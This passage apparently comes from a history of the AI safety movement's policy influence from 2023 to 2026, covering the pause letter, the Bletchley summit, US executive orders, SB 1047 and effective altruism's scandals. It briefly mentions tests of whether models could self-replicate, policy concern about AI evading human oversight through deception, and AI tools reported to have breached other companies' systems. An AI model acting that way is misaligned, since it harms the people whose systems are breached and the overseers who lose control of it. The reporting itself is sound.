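*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), the first warning, is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, which had organised the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 signatories (Fortune, 2023), and the total eventually passed 31,000.

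No laboratory paused. Even people who feared advanced AI had reasons not to sign, since they could doubt that six months would help or that every company would stop. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw existing products. The signatures were another weakness, because people could add names through an online form and the institute had to invite corrections from anyone listed by mistake. Musk was setting up an AI company at the time, so critics could ask whether he wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up.

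On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, avoided most of these problems by publishing a one-sentence statement that requested no specific action. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Staff confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had co-written the paper about the cleaning robot.

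The most valuable names were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for research that underlies modern AI, and they were the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Hinton had not signed the pause letter, as Bengio had, but he had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Until recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. Dismissing it became harder once Hinton and Bengio agreed with it, because nobody could plausibly say that the two did not understand AI. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign, and neither did Meta's leaders, so the statement showed that eminent scientists took the risk of extinction seriously but not that scientists agreed about it.

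The statement also reversed the tactic of *Concrete Problems*, which used the example of a broken vase. Highly respected people were now talking about extinction. According to the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and a short statement might help.

But the statement was easy to sign because it demanded nothing. The three chief executives could endorse it and keep building the technology, and a government could accept the warning without passing a law. The pause letter had at least proposed measures for governments, such as tracking large computing facilities and marking AI-generated content. Both ideas were in American policy by the end of October, though others had proposed them too.

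### Britain's taskforce and summit

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, according to UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023). The extinction statement came later, so it cannot have prompted the taskforce, but it probably did more to bring about the summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reports that policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak, visiting the White House days after the statement, promoted a global meeting on AI. Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, thought the March letter had first stirred Sunak.

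Sunak had other reasons to take up the subject. Britain wanted influence after Brexit and investment from AI companies. Joe White, its technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the Group of Seven. Existential risk was the community's strangest concern, but it was useful to Sunak partly because no other government had taken the lead on it.

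People from the community helped with the preparations. Paul Christiano, who had gone from MIRI's first workshop to running a safety team at OpenAI, joined the taskforce's advisory board, as did Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety, RAND, Redwood Research and ARC Evals, a group from Christiano's research centre that tested whether AI models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Byline Times (2023) pointed out that when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Christiano was working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and living with Holden Karnofsky. The taskforce also worked with organisations outside the community, including a cybersecurity firm and a nonprofit that would help it test AI's social effects.

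Before the summit, Sunak pressed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). He largely succeeded. On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) at Bletchley Park. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though they did not use the word "extinction", and warned of problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI pursue what people want, which Yudkowsky had called Friendliness.

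The declaration committed governments to cooperate and meet again, but not to regulate. Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Tudorache replied that it made no sense to see a substantial risk "and then you do nothing about it". On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, discussed safety testing with the leading AI companies, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

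The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Sunak had announced the week before the summit. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that it had recruited 23 technical researchers and that Geoffrey Irving, who had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, was joining as a research director. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at Bostrom's institute, became chief technology officer, according to AISI. Bengio later chaired the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence by 100 experts, advised by a panel that included representatives of 30 countries. This came close to what Haas meant by an epistemic community, because governments were now choosing the experts and asking them what was known.

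### Biden's order and its threshold

President Biden signed an order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) addressed the community's concerns mostly in section 4. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. Until officials set other criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report them too. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days.

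Like the asteroid hunters' target, the threshold was something people could count. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computing it will use, but nobody can yet tell what the finished model will be able to do. Computing is only a rough guide to danger, though. The threshold was also above what any known model had used, so few companies had much to report at first.

The order addressed the fear of losing control of AI in two places. It defined the relevant models partly by their dangerous abilities, which included helping with weapons and cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. It also asked companies to report any tests of a model's capacity for "self-replication or propagation".

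Some of the people who influenced the order are known. Jason Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan says he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. In a letter to Matheny released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the Republican senator Ted Cruz accused RAND of an "outsized role" in section 4. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, and said the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had given the Senate six weeks earlier. Cruz was hostile to the order, calling it a plan to control speech, but RAND also acknowledges contributing. Its spokesperson said it had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

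### California's SB 1047

Biden's order only required companies to report what they were doing. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make them take precautions. California allows outside groups to formally sponsor bills, and this one had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which wanted to curb the power of big technology companies.

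The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan and test for the ability to cause disasters
- be able to switch off models under their direct control
- protect employees who reported dangers

The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cloud. In their joint release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) described the dangers as chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and automated crime. They did not mention extinction, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund belonged to the organisation that had published the extinction statement 16 months earlier.

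The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to California Compute. Legislators then weakened it, replacing a planned new regulator with a nine-member board within an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. They also removed the threat of perjury charges over safety certifications and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the changes, then called the bill good on balance. Hinton, Bengio, Musk, several large unions and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies supported it.

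Business groups said the bill would drive innovation out of California. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, warned of "tremendous risk" to California's position as a global hub. Some academics with no company to protect also objected, mainly because they used openly released models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer cannot switch off other people's copies or foresee every use of them, so fear of liability might stop companies from releasing such models. The final bill partly met this objection by limiting the switch-off requirement to models a company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers of open models could still worry about liability.

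Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that regulating only the largest models could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the rules ignored how companies used a model, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.

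Newsom's first objection was sound. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of a model that competed with leading American ones. But that objection is a reason to broaden the law, not to veto it. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The second objection is weaker for the dangers the bill addressed, because a model normally used to answer customers' questions might still help someone make a weapon.

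Newsom appointed a panel to advise on a better approach. It included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had recently co-founded an AI company and had opposed the bill, partly to protect open models. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

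Throughout these debates, critics complained that talk of extinction distracted governments from harms AI was already doing. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that concern about existential risk "often eclipsed" the harms of corporate control over AI and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. The political analyst Ian Bremmer told VentureBeat that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, "logically every other kind of ...".

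The Bletchley summit is the critics' best evidence. The British government built the summit's agenda around frontier AI, and ITPro Today's source said that Vice President Kamala Harris's office had helped get civil society leaders invited. One of them was Deborah Raji, who had criticised the funded fellows' focus on extinction. Britain was also funding tests of frontier models while proposing no new law on the harms Raji worried about.

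The American evidence suggests the opposite. Biden's order had separate principles on workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the same month that he vetoed the bill on catastrophes. The EU also completed its law in 2024, having started work on it long before the warnings. Some advocates, including the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, campaigned on both kinds of harm, and those two groups published a joint letter about them in October 2023.

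Nobody seems to have measured what governments would have done without the warnings. Congress passed no major law on either kind of risk in 2023 or 2024, which suggests its reluctance to regulate technology mattered more than competition between the two causes. The critics have a stronger case about money. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized resources" that longtermists and effective altruists receive. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and RAND make this complaint easy to understand.

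### What outlasted Biden and Sunak

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The safety institutes continued under new names. In February Britain's new Labour government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within the government's standards agency, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). He told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical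 weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the centre as continuing the institute's core mission, while Carvao (2025) saw a turn towards speed and global competition. The centre's later work mostly supports MacKenzie. Christiano, whose appointment had reportedly caused unrest among the agency's staff, was still head of safety in late 2025. UPI (2026) reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026. That month, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

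In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced models, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It revived the idea that the government should examine powerful models early, but left out most of what the safety community had got into the earlier text:

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Initially, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability |
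| What companies do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with trusted partners |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Workers and civil rights | A separate principle for each | Not covered |

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes this as a shift from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security. According to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), the White House completed the details of the voluntary tests at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that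 the White House had not published the framework. Outsiders therefore could not judge how demanding the tests were.

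## Scandals and critics, and what they cost, 2022 to 2025

In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors. Over the next year, the AI safety community got more access to governments than ever before, while effective altruism, which funded much of its work, went through a series of scandals.

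### FTX and the warnings about its founder

Bankman-Fried owed his career partly to the movement. William MacAskill met him in 2013, when he was an undergraduate at MIT, and persuaded him to take a high-paying job in finance and give the money away. In 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, started a trading firm, Alameda Research, and planned to donate half its profits. Most of the early staff were effective altruists, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had admired Yudkowsky's work, lent the firm $110 million in cryptocurrency.

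The partnership lasted only a few months. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, describes a meeting in April 2018 at which Alameda's other managers asked Bankman-Fried to resign. In their planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to resign, so they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

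According to four people who knew of the conversations, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky and the philosopher Nick Beckstead in the weeks before that meeting and the months after it. MacAskill reportedly dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had reported on the same dispute soon after the bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried left the Centre's board in 2019, but MacAskill kept promoting him. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce the two men. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

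By then Beckstead was running Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund. It gave away more than $160 million in under nine months, including $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, also spent heavily on politics. A group he funded put more than $10 million into a Democratic primary in Oregon to support Carrick Flynn, who had co-written CSET's paper on chip controls and was campaigning on pandemic prevention. The money made Flynn well known, but Bankman-Fried's motives became an issue in the race, and Flynn got about half as many votes as the winner.

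FTX's collapse wiped out more than $8 billion of its customers' money. The Future Fund's staff resigned together. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees they could no longer support. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

None of this shows that the movement's leaders knew about the fraud. The people who warned them told TIME that they had not reported any specific crime, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after most of the warnings. Some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier quarrels at the Centre, but those quarrels do not explain why half a company resigned. The leaders had good reason to doubt Bankman-Fried's honesty, and they still lent him their reputations. That was a serious error of judgement by a few people, and it is weak evidence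 against the researchers who later took the fund's grants.

### Misconduct, a boardroom and six deaths

In February 2023 TIME published an article in which several women described sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism. One trustee of Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent charity, resigned after saying he was a man described in one of the accounts. The article also covered men on the edges of the Bay Area's rationalist scene who held no position in any effective altruist organisation. It showed that some women had been badly treated and that some had found it hard to complain, but nobody had comparable figures to tell whether this happened more often than in other young, mostly male communities. The Centre commissioned a survey on harassment later that year.

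OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at CSET, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of Effective Ventures. Many commentators therefore described the affair as an attempted coup by people afraid of AI.

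The evidence for that is weak. One of the other two directors was OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the other, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat when Altman returned. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a concern about the safety of its products. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But the directors said almost nothing in public during the crisis, which left others free to supply a motive. The community also lost practical influence, because Toner and McCauley gave up seats from which they could have overruled the management of a leading AI company.

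The last case was the most lurid and had the least to do with AI policy. The "Zizians", named after a blogger called Ziz, were a small group that had split from the Bay Area rationalists. They were already hostile to the community by 2019, when police arrested four of them at a protest against a rationalist event. Investigators linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of a landlord in California, a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's own members.

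The members had met through rationalist circles and used the community's ideas, but that is very little evidence about the thousands of others who read the same blogs. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) blurs this distinction. One paragraph lists Harry Potter fan fiction, a sex worker's popular writing, the six deaths, and a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy. Even if each item is accurate, the list is not evidence that AI is safe.

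### How much damage the scandals did

FTX did not make effective altruism famous. Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults before and after the collapse, and checked whether those who claimed to have heard of the movement could explain what it was:

| Survey | Claimed to have heard of it | Probably had | Clearly had |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
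| July–September 2024 | 12% | 2% | Under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

The decline may not be real. Rethink Priorities warned in *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, the source of the 2022 estimates, that its figures were probably too high, partly because some people seemed to have looked the term up. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* treats the October 2023 results as roughly in line with the earlier ones, and in either case awareness did not jump.

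Among the few people who clearly knew of the movement, *Pulse 2024* found that 51% still had a positive view of it and 38% a negative one. Rethink Priorities reported that, in 2025, people who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower than those who had not. FTX may have caused that difference, but people who follow financial scandals may also be harder to impress in general.

General opinion is a poor guide to the movement's standing with officials, however. West (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, concluded from survey results that most outsiders had barely noticed. Only 13 of 233 students who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX when asked what it was or where they had come across it. When a reader asked whether anyone had studied groups closer to the movement, such as AI researchers and the Bay Area technology industry, West knew of no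 plans to do so. West had also heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed, but doubted that outsiders cared as much as they supposed.

FTX's collapse affected the members much more. In Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 951 members rated their satisfaction with the community before and after the collapse, and 43% gave a lower score afterwards while only 4% gave a higher one. The paper called the fall in satisfaction "significant, but small", though it looks larger when measured by the share of members whose scores fell. More than 30% of members said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures.

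A year later satisfaction was slightly lower again, at 6.77 out of 10 compared with 6.99. By then FTX was one of several complaints. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers asked what had made members dissatisfied in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*. Of the 304 people who answered, 16% complained that the movement paid too much attention to AI and the far future, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, 4% named OpenAI, and 3% named scandals involving harassment. These figures probably understate the damage, because people who had left in disgust were unlikely to fill in the survey.

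The most obvious financial cost was the end of the Future Fund. Fundraisers told West that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about building the movement, while others gave more to fill the gap. West's best guess was that fundraising for particular causes, rather than the movement, had hardly suffered. AI grants are consistent with this, as Open Philanthropy gave RAND $26 million in 2023, the year after the collapse.

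The community's access to governments grew throughout this period. Britain announced its AI taskforce in April 2023, a month after TIME reported the warnings about Bankman-Fried. The jury convicted him on 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. On the same day, ministers at Bletchley Park discussed safety tests with AI companies.

The scandals may still have done harm. ChatGPT had created a sudden demand for people who understood advanced AI, and the community might have gained even more from it without the bad publicity. But officials were mostly dealing with people whose standing did not depend on effective altruism, such as Jason Matheny and Geoffrey Hinton. The community had spent years placing people like Matheny and winning over scientists like Hinton, and that work protected the cause when effective altruism's name became a liability.

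### One bundle, with roots in eugenics?

Other critics objected more to the movement's ideas than to its conduct. In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that seven movements form one "TESCREAL bundle". Gebru is a computer scientist who had left Google after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, and Torres is the former longtermist who had found Bostrom's email. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of superintelligent machines), cosmism (a vision of spreading through space and merging with technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the article is about how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost any intellectual task, became a dominant goal in AI.

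Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out the answer. Early eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. From the 1990s a second wave hoped to do it within one generation through genetic engineering. Gebru and Torres trace all seven movements back to the first wave through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists had developed. They add three kinds of evidence that the connection is still alive:

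- The movements share members and donors, and many people belong to several at once.
- They share a story in which AI brings either paradise or doom.
- Their members are preoccupied with IQ, and leading figures have made racist statements or supported Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence.

Gebru and Torres conclude that these beliefs drive the race to build AGI, although they accept that many people in the race do not hold them.

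The history is mostly sound. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by selecting embryos. The overlap in people and money is also easy to document, from the Extropians' mailing list to Open Philanthropy's grants.

But movements with a shared ancestry can hold different beliefs. Galton also laid some of the foundations of modern statistics, and people don't reject drug trials because of this. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine close to effective altruism, Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions common in Silicon Valley, but objects that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared all their conclusions. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen,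 who thinks that slowing it down would lead to deaths. Someone can also donate to malaria charities, or worry about AI, without wanting to become posthuman.

The article's best argument, which does not depend on its claims about eugenics, is that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because engineers normally test a product against its purpose. Many AI safety researchers would agree, though they draw a different conclusion. Gebru and Torres also complain that talk of extinction lets companies call themselves safety organisations while avoiding responsibility for harm they are already doing. This fairly describes some companies' incentives, but it is not evidence for or against the danger of extinction.

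The acronym spread before the article came out. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records that some AI ethics researchers were already using it to argue that AI alignment research lacked moral and intellectual legitimacy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the article to argue that the "humanity" these movements hope to save does not really include Black and other marginalised people.

Other critics made their case without mentioning eugenics. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of the German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch attack the arithmetic used to weigh extinction risk. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights. They say this makes guesswork look more precise than it is, because estimates of the risk from AI are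 only personal judgements.

Their criticism works well against longtermists who rely on tiny probabilities, but less well against most people who worry about AI, who, as Brennan notes, generally expect very powerful systems soon. A 10% chance of disaster within 30 years would alarm even someone who cared only about people now living. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely the disaster is, which neither the history of eugenics nor the ethics of future generations can settle.

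Müller and Spielkamp also argue that the funded fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels". The placement is evidence of access rather than influence. Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he was an obvious choice to help lead the Senate's work on AI, with or without the fellow.

### Dropping the name

Effective altruist organisations responded to FTX's collapse partly by changing how they were run. Effective Ventures agreed to return about $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022, and began turning its projects, including 80,000 Hours, into independent organisations. It also hired a law firm, which found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but Effective Ventures did not publish the full report. Leaders said little during the investigation, and some members resented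 this. Seven months after the collapse, Michael Plant told West that he could not think of any major change that anyone had proposed or made.

Many members stopped using the name. In the survey by Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 31% said they no longer referred to "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects, and another 15% had stopped promoting it for a time. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said the new name reflected its growing work with other donors, which was true, but it probably also welcomed dropping a name that critics had attacked for years.

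Whether such an omission protects a message or conceals something depends mostly on what the listener needs to know. An engineer who explains how to test an AI model for hacking ability has no duty to mention a favourite charity or a view on posthumans, because the listener can check the claim without knowing either. But when someone asks to be trusted, or recommends a policy that would benefit a funder or a friend, the listener would reasonably want to know about their connections.

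The founders of Anthropic are the hardest case. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei, its president, told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. She may have been sincere, since the movement has no membership list and people change their minds or dislike labels. Her brother Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has also kept his distance from the movement.

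But the ties were unusually close. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic two months before the interview. Dario Amodei had signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Bankman-Fried led the second, with about $500 million from FTX. Avital Balwit, one of the five people who resigned from the Future Fund, became Dario Amodei's chief of staff.

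None of these facts makes Anthropic's warnings about AI false, but the denial was a problem because anyone could look them up. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. The disclosure attracted little attention at the time. Eight years later the same ties made her answer look evasive, and the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism in 2026 gave opponents a new reason to bring them up. Even if she disliked the label, she could have said that she had close friends and family in the movement, agreed with it about some things and did not consider herself a member. That answer would have been much harder to use against her.

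## Plain speech or caution: the dispute within AI safety, 2014 to 2026

Daniela Amodei had played down her ties to a movement. Some people in AI safety accuse their colleagues of playing down how dangerous they think the technology is, which matters more. By several accounts, many people in the field would like governments to halt development of the most powerful AI, at least for a while. In public they more often ask for safety tests or reports, which a politician might agree to. The community has argued for years about whether this is sensible or dishonest.

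### Why advocates hold back

The theory behind caution comes from Hollander (1958), *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, which tried to explain why leaders seem to follow their group's norms closely and yet have the most freedom to change them. Hollander proposed that people build up "idiosyncrasy credit", a store of good impressions that lets them depart from a group's expectations up to a point without being punished. They have a separate balance with each group, and they earn credit by being good at the group's main task or by having status outside it. Odd behaviour uses credit up, and anyone who runs out no longer belongs to the group. Hollander expected that an American who publicly supported communism in 1958 would run out very quickly.

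Wildeford (2014), in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely*, gave effective altruists much the same advice, apparently before learning that psychologists had a name for the idea. Someone who asks friends to give away half their income, become vegan, sign up for cryonics and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but might succeed by asking for just one of these. Wildeford suggested dressing normally and asking for ordinary policies that are nearly as good, such as bigger tax credits for low-paid workers instead of a universal basic income. He also suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI and say little about it on sites such as 80,000 Hours, which put AI at the top of its list two years later. He admitted that the evidence for his advice was not great.

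Other members of the community objected that the budget isn't fixed, because people can earn more points by being useful or famous. An odd belief can also win over listeners who share it. *The economy of weirdness* gives the example of someone who argues for abolishing the minimum wage. Some listeners will like that person more and others less, and those who like the proposal will probably like other free-market proposals too. Holding odd views that fit together can therefore be a good way to win devoted followers, though they may all be on one side of politics.

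Hollander also thought that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same odd behaviour, a point Wildeford's advice leaves out. Geoffrey Hinton could talk about extinction and remain one of the world's most respected computer scientists, but a 25-year-old congressional fellow who did so might not get another meeting. People near the bottom may also feel free to speak, because they have little to lose. According to *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited* (Prato, Kypraios and colleagues, 2019), the dominant hypothesis in management research is that people and firms in the middle of a hierarchy conform most. This roughly fits AI safety, where the bluntest warnings have come from famous scientists and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post to lose, while think tank staff have been more careful. Even Hinton, though, waited until he had left Google to speak so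 bluntly.

Cautious advocates also worry about polarisation. If AI safety became one party's cause, the other might oppose whatever safety advocates asked for. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* points out that honest people can contribute to polarisation. Someone who keeps announcing that two leaders want to destroy each other may be right, but may still make them more likely to become or remain enemies.

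Another worry is that warnings attract money, because saying that a technology could overpower humanity implies that it will be extremely powerful. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the development of AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his claim has some basis, since DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through MIRI's Singularity Summit. The worry was much more reasonable in 2010 than after ChatGPT's release, when investors already knew that AI might be powerful.

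### The charge of lying

In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour attacked the cautious approach in an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They said they had heard the same reasoning from many people in AI safety, politics and business. These people thought progress towards AGI should stop but didn't expect it to, so they campaigned for something feasible and didn't mention stopping, in order to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably gives listeners false beliefs even if every sentence is true.

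Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises to build more powerful models only if its safety measures keep up. According to Leahy and Alfour, people who privately wanted a halt praised these policies much more loudly than they mentioned the halt. The companies could then present a halt as an extreme demand that even the safety community did not support.

The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lying", on the grounds that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Alfour answered other critics in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*. He defined a lie as "anti-information", anything that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He included accidents and cases where people sincerely repeat their group's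 bad arguments.

That definition is too broad to be much use as an accusation, and the reply about the minimum wage is right that asking for less than you want is not dishonest. But the comparison works only if the campaigner would admit to wanting $20. Someone who privately wants $20 and tells legislators that $20 would be extreme is misleading them, and this is close to what Leahy and Alfour complained about.

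Critics complained most about the silence of Paul Christiano, whose research centre had promoted responsible scaling policies. That same month, Christiano published a defence of the policies, which also said that a long, well-enforced worldwide pause would reduce the risk further if governments were united behind it. So someone could publicly support the modest measure while being open about preferring a stronger one.

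### How softened messages might backfire

Leahy and Alfour's practical argument was that silence hides how many people agree. If many people want a halt but each thinks the idea is unpopular, most will keep quiet, and the few who speak will look like cranks. Joe Collman, in a comment reprinted in *AI #35*, wanted everyone with influence over policy to know that many experts considered a halt the ideal solution, and that the main argument against it was about whether it was achievable. Officials who have never heard this are unlikely to try to make a halt achievable.

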